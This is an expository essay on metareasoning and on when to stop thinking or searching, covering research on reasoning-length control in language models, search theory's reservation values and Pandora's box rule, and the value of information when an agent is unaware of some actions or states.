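The objection pjeby raised on LessWrong seems to apply fully here. A program that estimates the value of computation spends time on the estimate. Presumably it should do that only when the estimate is worth having, but deciding whether it is also takes time, and so on.

In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lin, Kolobov and colleagues discuss this regress, and their formulation contains the usual reply, which is to treat computing as one more action in a single decision problem, with no second system above it. They imagine a Mars rover planning its route as a sandstorm approaches. The state of the problem includes both the world and the planning program, so computing improves the plan but also lets the storm get closer. The rover compares the long-run results of computing for another moment with those of following its current plan, and does whichever is better.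 Ahmed and Salow similarly made "listen to the tip, then choose" a third row in the table.

This answers the objection in principle, but the agent still has to solve the enlarged problem. Lin and colleagues prove that it is at most polynomially harder than the original, but the rover was already short of time for the original. Writing down the enlarged problem may also require running the planner to the end to see what it would conclude, and by then the agent no longer needs to decide how long to run it. So the agent again has to divide its time between planning and deciding how much to plan.

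In practice, Lin and colleagues fall back on the myopic assumption that the agent will never think again after the current step. They point out that their program can still think later because it repeats the estimate at every step. This helps the rover, whose situation keeps changing, but it wouldn't help the agent choosing between A and B, because by the next step that agent has already taken A.

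The regress stops at a top level that the program runs without evaluating it. Horvitz and colleagues suggested working out such control rules in advance when analysing them on the spot would take too long, and Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, studied how to divide resources between reasoning and reasoning about it. If the top level takes little computation, the agent can't waste much time on it. Callaway and colleagues tested this on a problem in which an emergency manager has 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate before a tornado. Each weather simulation takes between 15 minutes and 16 hours. Their learned rule needed 1 to 3 milliseconds to choose the next simulation, and even if 3.6 seconds were allowed for each choice, the manager would have time for at most one fewer simulation. The rule led to better evacuation decisions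 than dividing the simulations equally among the cities.

pjeby was therefore right that a working program needs something extra to manage its uncertainty, but wrong that this must lead to a third system and a fourth. The price is that nothing guarantees the top rule is the best one for the problem at hand. Its justification is that it did well on the problems its designers tried, so a program facing an unfamiliar problem may stop too early and have no way of noticing.

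How much an agent loses by taking more time can also be hard to determine, because the world may change while the agent is learning. In *Value of Information in Dynamic Decision Making*, Shaiderman and Solan (2026) study an agent that must say where a moving target is on a given future date, such as a navy tracking a submarine. Each extra day gives the navy another chance to look, but the submarine also moves again. If the navy starts with a good idea of where the submarine is, each added day can lower its chance of being right on the final day.

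The problem also has a philosophical version that doesn't depend on running time. Douven (2002), in *Decision theory and the rationality of further deliberation*, objects that Bayesian decision theory takes an agent's options as given, and so leaves out features of the situation that matter when we judge its decision. An agent that takes A without testing B has maximised expected utility over those two options, but we might still reasonably say that it should have thought longer. Douven argues that a recognisably Bayesian account can accommodate such features, which fits the reply that the agent can treat deliberating as one of its options. That reply fits less well when the point of thinking longer is to come up with an option C, since the agent would then be putting a value on finding something it hasn't thought of.

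### Language models that ration their reasoning

Language models often write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Each token (a word or part of a word) takes time and money, so they face the same question of when to stop. De Sabbata, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, trained three small models with a reward based on the value of computation. For a question x, a correct answer y and a chain of reasoning z, the reward is

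log P(y | z, x) − log P(y | x) − 0.1 × log(number of tokens in z).

The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raises the probability that the model gives the correct answer, and the last is the cost. The model wrote four chains for each training question, and the researchers trained it on the one with the highest reward among those that led to the right answer. The questions covered school science, common sense, arithmetic word problems and logical deduction. The comparison was with STaR, a similar method that selects chains for correctness and ignores their length:

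| Model | Accuracy: STaR | Accuracy: value-based reward | Reasoning tokens: STaR | Reasoning tokens: value-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 63.2% | 64.7% | 157 | 123 |
| Llama-3-8B | 63.9% | 64.4% | 120 | 96 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.1% | 60.5% | 157 | 114 |

The models used 20% to 27% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy, and the small gains are within the margin of error. They used 36% to 37% fewer tokens than the same models did when prompted to reason step by step without this training.

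This method applies Russell and Wefald's rule loosely. Calculating the reward requires the correct answer, so the model can't do it for a new question. Instead, training gives it a habit of writing shorter chains. The researchers also kept the best of the four chains even if its reward was negative, whereas under the original rule the model would then not reason at all. The reward also measures the correct answer's probability rather than whether the model's answer changes. Reasoning that raises the probability of a correct one-word answer from 60% to 90% gets a reward of about 0.41 before the penalty for computation, although a model that always gives its most probable answer would have been right anyway. Tuisov proves that information gain and the value of a computation coincide when the task is to give probabilities and the score is logarithmic, but these models' answers were marked right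 or wrong.

It is also unclear how much of the saving came from matching effort to difficulty. All the models, including those that had only been prompted, wrote less on easy questions, and the researchers had deliberately chosen example prompts with longer reasoning for harder questions.

Token savings can be misleading too. *The Evolution of Thought* (2025) reports that, over a middle range of reasoning lengths, a model compensates for having its reasoning cut short by writing a longer answer. A fair comparison therefore has to count the answer's tokens as well.

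Later work looks more directly at when to stop. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that longer chains are often no more likely to be correct, and that models already contain a usable signal for when to stop, but the usual way of generating text obscures it. *Settle* (2026) trains a model to end its reasoning once its answer has stopped changing, though that answer can still be wrong. The training labels come from complete chains, so an answer that holds for a while and changes later counts as a reason to continue. This avoids the myopic mistake of stopping because the next step alone would change nothing. The method scored 1.42 percentage points higher than a fine-tuned baseline while using 25.2% fewer tokens. It also beat the original model capped at 4,096 tokens by 7.03 points while using 6.8% fewer tokens, so the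 improvement didn't come just from a smaller budget.

A model may also be making no progress. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) uses one threshold to stop when the model is confident and another to give up early on problems it probably can't solve. The user sets a limit on the risk of error. The value of computation is low in both cases, since more reasoning is unlikely to produce a better answer. A rule based on uncertainty alone would keep the model working on an unsolvable problem, because the model would remain unsure.

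Rationing computation across several questions is harder, because the agent must weigh what tokens would achieve on one question against what they could achieve on another, as with the saved simulations in Go. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) concludes that reasoning models fail at this. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) had more success with an agent that reasons explicitly about how to use its remaining computation. On four benchmarks with three frontier models, this agent did better than direct control in every matched comparison at the main budgets, partly by using more of its allowance. It also kept improving at budgets where the ordinary agents often levelled off.

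## Paying to find one more option

An agent with two known options, worth −1000 and −1002, acts at once because it has nothing else to choose from. Suppose it can pay to find a third option, knowing how likely each possible find is but not which one it will get. Economists have studied this problem since the 1960s, mostly for people looking for a low price or a better job.

### The reservation value

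Let y be the value of the best option the agent already has, and X the value of the option that the next search will reveal. After the search the agent keeps the better of the two, so it gains X − y if X is higher and nothing otherwise. If a search costs c, in units of utility, one more search pays when E[max(X − y, 0)] is greater than c. The reservation value z is the value of y at which the agent is indifferent:

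c = E[max(X − z, 0)].

This resembles the formula for perfect information about two options. In that case the agent could take either option without looking, but here it must pay to reveal X before it can take it.

Suppose the value of a new option is uniformly distributed between 0 and 100. The chance that it beats z is (100 − z)/100, and the average margin when it does is (100 − z)/2, so the expected gain is (100 − z)²/200. The reservation value is the z at which this gain equals the search cost c, which gives z = 100 − √(200c). Searches costing 2, 8 and 32 therefore have reservation values of 80, 60 and 20.

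An agent holding an option worth 50 should therefore reject it and keep looking if a search costs 2 or 8, and accept it if a search costs 32. The threshold is a search cost of 12.5, the average gain from one more search.

Many searches find nothing. If a search costs 2 but turns up an option only a quarter of the time, the expected gain is a quarter of what it was, and z falls from 80 to 60, the same as for a search that costs 8 and always succeeds. Stigler (1961), in *The Economics of Information*, the article that started this literature, made the same adjustment by dividing the cost of search by the fraction of contacts who are useful. He estimated that fewer than one in a hundred random families would want to buy a particular used car within a month. Selling door to door would therefore cost more than a hundred times as much per offer as it would if every family were interested, and Stigler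 thought this was why people use dealers and classified advertisements.

The next table follows an agent that keeps searching until it finds something above its reservation value:

| Cost of a search | Reservation value | Chance that a search succeeds | Average number of searches | Average value of the accepted option | Average total cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | 20% | 5 | 90 | 10 | 80 |
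| 8 | 60 | 40% | 2.5 | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| 32 | 20 | 80% | 1.25 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| 2, finding something a quarter of the time | 60 | 10% | 10 | 80 | 20 | 60 |

The net result equals the reservation value in every row. To see why, let v be the value of searching for as long as one likes. The agent pays c, sees X, and then either takes it or starts again with v, so v = −c + E[max(X, v)]. Subtracting v from both sides gives the equation for z. The reservation value is therefore both the threshold for accepting an option and the expected net result of searching. McCall (1970), in *Economics of Information and Job Search*, derived the equation by subtracting the average total cost from the average accepted offer, as in the table, and credited the method to Kenneth Arrow's unpublished class notes.

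The rule looks only one search ahead, which is enough here. The agent's best option can only improve as it searches, so the gain from another search can only shrink. If one more search isn't worth making on its own, it isn't worth making as the first of several. Looking only one step ahead was a mistake for the earlier agent because it needed two tests of option B before it could change its mind.

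Stigler's buyer instead calculates in advance how many sellers to canvass. In his example, half the sellers ask $2 and half ask $3, so the lowest price a buyer finds averages $2.50 after one seller, $2.25 after two, $2.125 after three and about $2.06 after four. If each visit costs 10 cents, the buyer does best by planning three visits, spending about $2.43 in all on average. A buyer who stops at the first $2 price makes two visits on average and spends an average of $2.20.

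### Boxes with different contents

So far every search has drawn from the same distribution. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, let the sources differ. His searcher, Pandora, faces several closed boxes, each with its own opening fee and its own known distribution for the reward inside. The rewards are independent. She can open boxes in any order and stop whenever she likes, but she keeps only one reward.

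In principle she would have to work out a plan for every sequence of boxes and every possible content. Weitzman proved that she can calculate a reservation value for each box separately, from the same equation as before, and follow two instructions:

- Open the closed box with the highest reservation value.
- Stop when the best reward so far is higher than the reservation value of every closed box.

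One box pays 60 for certain, and another pays 200 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. Each costs 5 to open. The safe box has a reservation value of 55, because 60 − 55 = 5. The risky box's reservation value z satisfies 0.2 × (200 − z) = 5, so z = 175. Pandora should open the risky box first because its reservation value is higher, even though its average payoff is lower (40 against 60).

If she opens the safe box first, she has 60, and the risky box is still worth opening because it offers a 20% chance of gaining another 140. She therefore always pays both fees and expects 0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 60 − 10 = 78. If she opens the risky box first, she stops when it contains 200. This gives her a 20% chance of saving the second fee of 5, so she expects 78 + 0.2 × 5 = 79.

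Pandora will probably want to look in both boxes anyway, so the order depends on which box is more likely to let her stop, not on their averages. For the same reason, the bottom of a box's distribution doesn't affect its place in the order. If the risky box paid 50 when it failed, its average would double to 80, but its reservation value would still be 175. But spreading out the top of the distribution raises the reservation value even if the average stays the same.

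Weitzman's own proof works by induction on the number of closed boxes. A shorter argument starts from the definition of z:

1. Because c = E[max(X − z, 0)], paying the fee costs Pandora the same on average as opening the box for free and handing over anything it contains above z.
2. Under that arrangement a box is worth at most the smaller of X and z to her. No plan can do better on average than always getting the highest of these capped values.
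3. A plan falls short of this limit if she finds more than z in a box and then takes another reward, because she has handed over the excess for nothing. It also falls short if she ends up with a box that doesn't have the highest capped value.
4. Weitzman's rule avoids both mistakes. Any find above a box's own z is also above the z of every box still closed, so she stops there and takes it.

In the example, the capped values are 55 for the safe box and either 175 or 0 for the risky one. Taking the higher value in each case gives an average of 0.2 × 175 + 0.8 × 55 = 79, as before.

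Getting the order wrong makes little difference here, or in Weitzman's example of a firm choosing which of two technologies to develop first. If the firm could develop only one, the stronger technology would be worth 55.5 and the weaker 19.7. Starting with the weaker one gives 56.3, and starting with the stronger one gives 55.9. Dropping the long shot altogether would be a bigger mistake. In the two-box example, it would reduce Pandora's expected value from 79 to 55.

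Small changes to the problem can also break the rule. If Pandora may open only one box, she should open the safe one. The rule also assumes that she must open a box before taking its contents, which is reasonable for a technology that someone must first develop but odd for a box that certainly holds 60. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, lets the searcher take a box unopened and shows that both the order and the stopping rule can then change. In the example, Pandora would open the risky box and, if it was empty, take the safe one without paying to look inside, which raises her expected payoff to 83.

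### A way out of a bad list

A loss shared by all the known options doesn't affect the value of information about them, but it can raise the value of searching for another option, because the new option may not share it.

Suppose the agent with options at −1000 and −1002 can also search, where each search lowers its payoff by 2 and finds an option worth between 0 and 100, uniformly distributed. Searching becomes another row in the table, with a value of 80, so the agent searches. If both known options fall by another 1000, searching is still worth 80 and its advantage over them grows. An agent with options at 1002 and 1000 has no reason to search, since nothing it could find is worth more than 100. Adding search therefore changes only the first agent's behavior, since both agents acted immediately without it.

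This at least partly answers pjeby's question about how a maximiser would find out that nothing on its list is acceptable. The maximiser compares the best option on the list with z. Changing the zero of the utility scale doesn't affect this comparison, because z shifts with the other utilities.

But an option is now "acceptable" if it is no worse than what the agent could expect by looking further, so it may still be bad. When each search costs 32, the agent accepts an option worth 21. McCall used the same reasoning to explain why some unemployed people stop looking for work. If searching costs more than a critical amount, a worker's reservation value falls below what they get by staying unemployed (benefits and leisure, for example), and their best policy is not to search. McCall added that this makes the presence of many discouraged workers no less deplorable.

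Searching also protects the agent less from bad known options when it can't repeat the search. Suppose it can search only once, with a 25% chance of finding anything. If its best known option is worth −1000, the search is worth 0.25 × 50 − 0.75 × 1000 − 2, or about −740. That is still better than acting now, but if the best known option got worse, the value of searching would fall by three quarters as much.

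Sometimes a newly found option is bad for the same reason as the present ones. In the earlier storm example, searching for a third route would not have helped the driver much if the storm would have delayed them there too. The agent therefore needs a distribution for X that accounts for whatever made its present options bad.

### When each find is also evidence

An agent that is wrong about the distribution can do badly. McCall points out that an overoptimistic job seeker stays unemployed too long and an overpessimistic one gives up too soon. The losses from these two errors can differ greatly. Suppose a search costs 2 and finds really range from 0 to 85. An agent that believes they range from 0 to 100 holds out for 80, needs 17 searches on average and nets 48.5, when it could have had 66.6. If instead finds range up to 100 and the agent believes they stop at 85, it accepts anything above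 66.6 and nets 77.3, less than 3 below the best possible. If finds really stopped at 80, an agent that expected them to reach 100 and never revised its beliefs would search for ever.

The natural remedy is to learn the distribution while searching. Stigler saw the problem but left it "for others to explore". McCall sketched an agent that revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule after every offer, and wrote that it would still accept any offer above a critical value, but would recalculate that value each time.

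*Searching for the Lowest Price When the Distribution of Prices Is Unknown* (Rothschild, 1974) models a shopper who learns about the distribution of prices while searching. Rothschild thought it absurd to suppose that shoppers know this distribution when economists themselves know so little about it. The set of prices the shopper would accept changes as they learn. It need not consist of all prices below some level, so a shopper may accept one price but refuse a lower one.

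An agent can sensibly do this. Suppose, for example, that all finds come from one of two sources, and the agent doesn't know which. The poor source always yields 40, and the rich one yields 60 or 100 with equal probability. Each search costs 5.

- If the agent finds 40, it knows it has the poor source. Further searching would only yield more 40s, so it accepts.
- If it finds 60, it knows it has the rich source. Another search has an even chance of gaining 40, so it refuses to stop at 60.

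No single threshold would lead the agent to accept 40 and reject 60. McCall's description remains true in a sense, since the agent compares each find with the value of continuing, but that value depends on the find. It is 35 after a 40 and 90 after a 60, so the better find is worth 20 more but raises the value of continuing by 55.

Rothschild also found that something close to the simple rule survives under certain conditions, such as when the agent's prior is a Dirichlet distribution. The agent then in effect treats its initial beliefs as a tally of earlier finds and adds one to the tally after each search. Suppose finds can be worth 40, 70 or 100, the agent starts with one imaginary find of each kind, and a search costs 6.5. If it first finds 70, the chance of finding 100 next is one in four by its tally, so another search has an expected gain of 7.5 and the agent continues. If the second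 search doesn't yield 100, the chance drops to one in five, the expected gain drops to 6, and the agent accepts the 70 it had turned down. The agent has a threshold at every stage, but the threshold falls as disappointing finds accumulate. In Rothschild's model, the set of finds the shopper will accept generally widens in this way, and after some finite number of searches the shopper will take anything.

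He suspected that the simple rule holds beyond the Dirichlet case, but that it would be hard to find other general examples where it could be proved. Lehrer and Li (2026), in *Bayesian Sequential Search with Censored Observations*, explain the difficulty by separating two effects of a find. It may improve the agent's best option, which always makes further search less valuable. It also changes the agent's beliefs, which can make further search either more or less valuable. The simple rule holds if the first effect always outweighs any increase in the value of search from the second.

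Looking only one search ahead is safe when the agent knows the distribution of finds, but it can make the agent stop too early when it must learn the distribution as it searches. Suppose finds are worth 1, 2, 3 or 4, each search costs 0.30, and the agent already has an option worth 1. It is 90% sure that it faces a poor distribution, in which 90% of finds are worth 1. It gives a 10% probability to a better one, in which 60% are worth 2 and 26% are worth 4. The next search has an expected gain of 0.299 before its cost, so an agent following the myopic rule stops at once. But there is a 9.6% chance that the search would find a 2. This would raise the probability of the better distribution to 62.5% and the expected gain from another search to 0.376, even though the agent would then hold a better option. After its cost, that second search would gain 0.076 on average, and the chance of this gain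 is enough to make the first search worthwhile.

Lehrer and Li's main result is that this happens less when the agent learns less from its failures. A rejected job applicant, for example, often learns only that they fell short of some standard. If each failed search reveals only that the find was no better than what the agent already had, the agent's beliefs change less, and the myopic rule is optimal under fairly mild conditions. If the agent sees every find exactly, the rule is optimal only under extremely restrictive conditions. Hiding information simplifies the best policy but doesn't make the agent better off.

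The same problem arises when the boxes differ. Weitzman thought that if their contents were correlated, it would be better, other things equal, to open a box from which Pandora could learn a lot about the others, but he saw no simple rule for choosing it. Adam (1999), in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, allowed for both different sources and learning, and showed that reservation values remain optimal for a large class of learning rules. According to Lehrer and Li, his result assumes that each source's reservation value can only fall, which excludes an encouraging find like the 2 above. For correlated boxes, *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations* (2023) generalises the reservation value to give a simple rule that is only approximately optimal, with a guaranteed limit on how far it can fall short.

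A program that faces a series of search problems can learn from the earlier ones. In *Contextual Pandora's Box*, Atsidakou, Caramanis and Gergatsouli (2022) give the program descriptive features of each box and have it learn to predict the box's reservation value. As it solves more problems, its average shortfall relative to a searcher that knows every distribution shrinks towards zero. Predicting each box's average would not help it decide the order in which to open them, as the boxes with averages of 60 and 40 show.

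### Drawing answers from a language model

Best-of-N is a common way to get a better answer from a language model. It generates a fixed number of answers, scores each with a second model (a reward model) and keeps the highest-scoring one, much as Stigler's buyer plans three visits in advance. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) treats each answer as a box that costs something to open. The program doesn't know the distribution of scores, so it learns a stopping threshold as it goes, after adjusting for differences in score scale between prompts. On two standard datasets, this method matched Best-of-N with 15% to 35% fewer answers on average. *BEACON* (2025) applies Bayesian stopping to the same problem. It starts from the rule for a known distribution, in which the threshold depends only on the distribution and the cost, so it stays the same however many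 answers the program has drawn.

The theory assumes that opening a box reveals its true value, but a reward model gives only an estimate. A program that stops at the first high score therefore tends to stop on an answer that the reward model has overrated, which is an example of the optimizer's curse.

These searchers also know what kind of thing they will find, even when the distribution is unknown. Rothschild's shopper doesn't know how common each price is but has a complete list of the prices a shop might charge, and a program that draws answers will get another answer with a score. An agent that can't describe in advance what it might find has no such list from which to calculate z.

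## An agent that does not know all its actions

A first-time player of a video game may think that only the arrow keys do anything, when the game also responds to eye movements in front of a webcam. The player has never thought of using eye movements, so their decision table has no row for that action and they assign it no probability. Researchers call this condition unawareness, which differs from being unsure how good an action is. Someone who is unaware of an action can still suspect that they are missing something, which gives them a reason to look.

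### Exploring for new actions

Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, modeled an agent with this suspicion. They use a Markov decision process, which Hay and colleagues also used to model computation, but the agent initially knows only some of the available actions. They also give it an action called "explore", which in chess corresponds to thinking. Exploring doesn't change the world, but it may add a new action to those the agent knows.

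The agent can't describe what it is looking for, so the model includes only its chance of finding something. The discovery probability D(j, t) is the chance that attempt number t succeeds, given that all earlier attempts failed and j actions remain undiscovered. Halpern and his colleagues assume that finding an action is never harder when more remain undiscovered. How D changes with t depends on the search. If someone is feeling for the power button on a new phone, each failure rules out part of the surface, so D rises. If an agent tests possible actions at random, D stays constant. Halpern and his colleagues expect D to fall for a mathematician looking for a proof, because she increasingly believes that no proof exists.

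The last explanation is a little off. D is already conditional on there being something to find, so growing doubt about whether a proof exists doesn't lower it. D could still fall, for example because she tries the most promising approaches first.

In the main example, the agent has one action, which yields a reward of, say, 50 per step. It knows that exactly one other action exists and yields 100, but it doesn't know what that action is, much as a mathematician may know what a proof would be worth without having it. The probability of discovering the action on attempt t is 1/(t + 1)², which is 1/4 for the first attempt, 1/9 for the second, and so on.

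To fail t times, the agent has to fail at every attempt. Attempt k fails with probability 1 − 1/(k + 1)², which equals k/(k + 1) × (k + 2)/(k + 1). When we multiply these together for all the attempts, nearly everything cancels:

P(no discovery in t attempts) = (t + 2) / (2(t + 1)).

This is 75% after one attempt, 54.5% after ten and 50.5% after a hundred. It stays above 50% however long the agent explores, so no strategy can give the agent an expected payoff above 75 per step.

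Other discovery probabilities give very different results:

| Discovery probability at attempt t | Attempts for at most a 1% chance of missing the action | Attempts for at most 0.5% | Chance of missing it after 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44 | 51 | practically zero |
| 1/(t + 1) | 99 | 199 | 0.1% |
| 1/(t + 1)² | impossible | impossible | 50.05% |

The agent's chance of eventually finding the action depends on whether the discovery probabilities add up to infinity. An attempt with discovery probability D fails with probability 1 − D, which is never more than e^(−D), so the chance that every attempt so far has failed is at most e raised to minus the sum of their discovery probabilities. If that sum grows without limit, the chance of missing the action shrinks to zero, and the agent can learn to act almost as well as possible. If the sum stays finite and no single attempt is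 certain to succeed, there is always some chance that the agent never finds the action.

The impossibility theorem also requires that some action remain undiscovered and that the highest possible reward exceed what the known actions can achieve. With at least two states, the relevant sum is that of D(1, t). With only one state, it is the sum of D(j, t), where j is the actual number of undiscovered actions. Under these conditions, no algorithm can guarantee getting within some fixed distance of the best possible reward, even if the agent knows how many actions exist and what the highest reward is.

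Learning can still be slow even if the sum grows without bound. When the sum grows like the logarithm of the number of attempts, as it does for 1/(t + 1), the time needed is polynomial in the quantities that define the problem. When it grows only like the logarithm of a logarithm, the time can be exponential.

### How long to keep exploring

The URMAX algorithm extends RMAX, an earlier algorithm by Brafman and Tennenholtz. RMAX assumes that any action it hasn't tried often enough will earn the highest possible reward. This leads it to try every action, and it replaces the assumption with observed results as they accumulate. URMAX treats the "explore" action the same way, but only for a fixed number of attempts in each state. After that, it sets the reward for exploring there to minus infinity, so it never explores in that state again.

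The number of attempts is the smallest K₀ for which

D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + … + D(1, K₀) ≥ ln(4N/δ),

where N is an upper limit on the number of states and δ is the chance of overall failure that the designer will tolerate. If an action remains to be found in a state, K₀ attempts will miss it with probability at most δ/4N. With one state, δ = 4% and a constant D of 0.1, the sum has to reach ln 100, or about 4.6, so K₀ is 47. This is slightly more than the 44 in the table because the formula uses the e^(−D) approximation. With D = 1/(t + 1)², the sum never gets past 0.65, so K₀ doesn't exist.

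URMAX doesn't need to know the number of states or actions, or the highest reward. It starts with low guesses and keeps raising them. This relies on the assumption that having more undiscovered actions never makes discovery less likely. Without it, an agent could fail 1,000 times and not know whether to stop. For example, if the chance of discovery on try t with j actions undiscovered is 1/(t + j), an agent with 9,000 actions left to find has a 90% chance of failing 1,000 times in a row. If the best action's reward also grows with the number of actions, the agent could be missing nearly all the reward available.

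The theorem is about the long run, which limits its practical use. If exactly one of the 10^20 possible joint settings of the robot from the beginning is useful, testing settings at random gives a constant D of 10^(−20), so the sum is infinite and the robot will eventually find the setting. But a 99% chance of finding it takes about 4.6 × 10^20 tests, or nearly 15,000 years at a billion tests per second. Whether the sum is infinite also depends on attempts the agent hasn't made yet. Two problems can have the same discovery probabilities for the first million attempts even if the sum is infinite for one and finite for the other.

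The theorem also uses an agent's average reward over unlimited time, which a finite amount of exploring does not lower. If the reward lost by exploring matters, the agent should compare that loss with the expected gain from each attempt. Suppose finding the action adds 100 to the agent's total reward and each attempt subtracts 1. With D = 1/(t + 1)², the ninth attempt has a 1% chance of success, so its expected gain only equals the loss, and the agent can stop after eight. By then it has had a 44% chance of finding the action, and exploring for ever would only have raised this to 50%. The impossibility result therefore matters less to this agent than it might seem.

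With a constant D of 0.1, every attempt is worth 10 to an agent that knows the action exists, so it should continue until it finds the action. If the agent instead starts with a 50% probability that the action exists, each failure lowers that probability. After 21 failures it is below 10%, another attempt is worth less than 1, and the agent should stop. Looking only one step ahead is safe here because each failure lowers the value of trying again. If the action does exist, there is an 11% chance that the agent has missed it. This calculation requires a probability that the action exists, a discovery probability and a value for the action, and the agent could not get any of these by inspecting its list.

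### When the list is too short

An incomplete list also affects how much the agent thinks information is worth. Suppose there are two equally likely states, and write (100, 0) for an option that pays 100 in the first state and nothing in the second. The agent knows of (100, 0) and (0, 100). The table adds one option at a time to this pair:

| Options | Best expected utility now | Expected utility with perfect information | Value of perfect information |
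|---|---|---|---|
| (100, 0) and (0, 100) | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| The same, plus (90, 90) | 90 | 100 | 10 |
| The same, plus (200, −150) | 50 | 150 | 100 |

An agent that knows only the first two options would pay 30 for perfect information and end up with 70. If it had known about (90, 90), it could have had 90 without paying anything. It would also refuse to pay 80 for the information and end up with 50, but if it had known about (200, −150), it could have paid the 80 and ended up with 70. The limit of half a standard deviation does not prevent these mistakes, because it applies only to a choice between the original two options, for which it gives exactly 50.

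If the agent will never discover the third option, 50 is the correct value, because it can only use the information to choose between the two options it knows. The calculation goes wrong for an agent that might discover the option in time. Such an agent can't value exploring and observing separately and then add the results. Discovering (90, 90) alone is worth 40 and perfect information alone is worth 50, but together they are worth only 50. Discovering (200, −150) alone is worth nothing, but it adds another 50 if the agent will also get perfect information.

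Whitmeyer (2026), in *Making Information More Valuable*, shows that adding a single option makes every kind of information at least as valuable as before, whatever the agent's initial probabilities, if and only if the option is "refining". An option is refining if it is the best choice under some beliefs, and if the same existing option used to be best under all the beliefs where the new one is at least as good as the others.

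In the example, (100, 0) is the better original option when the first state has a probability of at least 50%. The option (200, −150) is best from 60% upwards, so it replaces only (100, 0) and is refining. The option (90, 90) is best between 10% and 90%, so it replaces both original options in that range and is not refining. Whitmeyer's own example is a doctor treating an injured hand, who can put it in a cast or do nothing. Surgery is refining, because it is best only when the doctor is confident that the bone is broken and displaced. Gentle exercise is not refining, because it is a reasonable compromise when the doctor is unsure, and a little more information would no longer change the treatment.

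A compromise can also make information more valuable. Suppose the first state has a probability of 95%, and a test confirms that state 90% of the time and otherwise leaves the agent at 50–50. With the original two options, the test is worth nothing, because (100, 0) is still at least as good as the alternative after an unclear result. If (90, 90) is also available, the agent can switch to it after an unclear result, so the test is worth 4.

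Whitmeyer also considers removing options, which is effectively what unawareness does. He finds that a removal that makes any difference can make every kind of information more valuable only if it removes every option that was uniquely best under some beliefs. So if the missing options matter, and at least one option the agent knows would be uniquely best under some beliefs even with the full list available, the agent undervalues some information. But it can't tell which information without knowing the payoffs of the missing options.

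### Unknown states

Much of the literature on unawareness is about agents that know all their actions but haven't thought of some states. This can be an easier problem than unknown actions. Halpern and colleagues point out that if a familiar action takes the agent to a new state and it knows what it can do there, it can continue using standard learning methods. But unknown states also affect how an agent values its options and interprets information.

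In *The value of information and the value of awareness*, Quiggin (2013) defines the value of awareness as the improvement in expected return when a decision-maker takes all possible states into account. He shows that this value and the value of information add up to a constant. Suppose the agent in the last example has never thought of the second state. It chooses (100, 0), whose true expected utility is 50. With only the two original options, becoming aware of the second state doesn't help it, and perfect information then adds 50. If (90, 90) is also available, becoming aware lets it choose that option and gain 40, and perfect information then adds 10, so the total is again 50.

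The value of awareness is what an aware agent gets minus what an unaware one gets, and the value of information is what an informed agent gets minus what an aware one gets. When we add them, the aware agent's result cancels. The sum then depends only on the best result available in each state, which (90, 90) doesn't change. Quiggin's proof covers convex sets of options, where the agent can also choose mixtures, but the same cancellation works in this example.

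The constant does change if a new option improves the best result in some state. An agent unaware of the second state would choose (200, −150), with a true expected utility of 25. Becoming aware would add 25, raising this to 50, and perfect information would add another 100, raising it to 150, so the sum is 125. Quiggin (2016), the published version of the paper, says that the sum is independent of the choice set "except for scale effects". The result is therefore little help with unknown actions, since an undiscovered action may be worth finding because it improves the best result in some state.

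The value of awareness also depends on how an unaware agent makes choices. Quiggin considers an alternative in which the agent doesn't distinguish between the two states and chooses only among options that pay the same in both. With (90, 90) on the list, it would already choose that option, so becoming aware of the distinction would be worth nothing instead of 40.

Free information can even harm an agent that is unaware of some states. *The value of information under unawareness* (Galanis, 2015) studies an agent that understands its actions and payoffs and has correct probabilities for the events it is aware of. Information can still have negative value for this agent because its awareness varies from state to state and it misunderstands what this variation reveals.

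For example, a machine has fault X, Y or Z, each with probability 1/3. A repair gains 3 if the fault is Y and loses 2 otherwise. The operator would normally decline it, since its expected value is −1/3. Someone then installs two buzzers, one that sounds for X or Y and another that sounds for Y or Z. The operator learns that a buzzer exists, and what it means, only by hearing it.

If the fault is X, the operator hears the first buzzer and concludes that X and Y are equally likely. The silence of the second buzzer rules out Y, but the operator doesn't know there is a second buzzer. The repair seems to have an expected value of 0.5, so they make it and lose 2. The same happens with fault Z. With fault Y, both buzzers sound and the operator gains 3. They therefore make the repair every time, for an average of −1/3, whereas without the buzzers they would have got 0. Good's theorem doesn't apply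 because the operator can use a buzzer's sound as evidence but not its silence. An operator who knew about both buzzers would make the repair only when both sounded, and would gain 1 on average.

### Putting a value on surprise

A designer can assign a number to the discovery of something the agent can't describe. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, do this for an agent that is unsure how its actions affect the world. The agent assigns probabilities to several causal models, which specify what influences what, but the true model may not be among them.

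One of their examples is a governor in colonial India who paid a bounty for dead cobras. In their version, he expects a utility of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it. But people breed cobras to collect the bounty, some of the snakes escape, and he gets −5. He abandons his model and cancels the scheme. In another example, a tribe performs a ritual every morning because it believes the sun would not rise otherwise. The sun always rises after the ritual, so the tribe never sees evidence against its belief. It is also certain of its model, so it sees no point in skipping a morning to check.

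To allow for the possibility that all its models are wrong, the agent uses two extra quantities. One is ξ(a), the probability that action a will lead to something none of its models can explain. The other is v*, the value it gives to learning something unforeseeable. The value of an action is then

ξ(a) × v* + (1 − ξ(a)) × (the value of a if nothing inexplicable happens).

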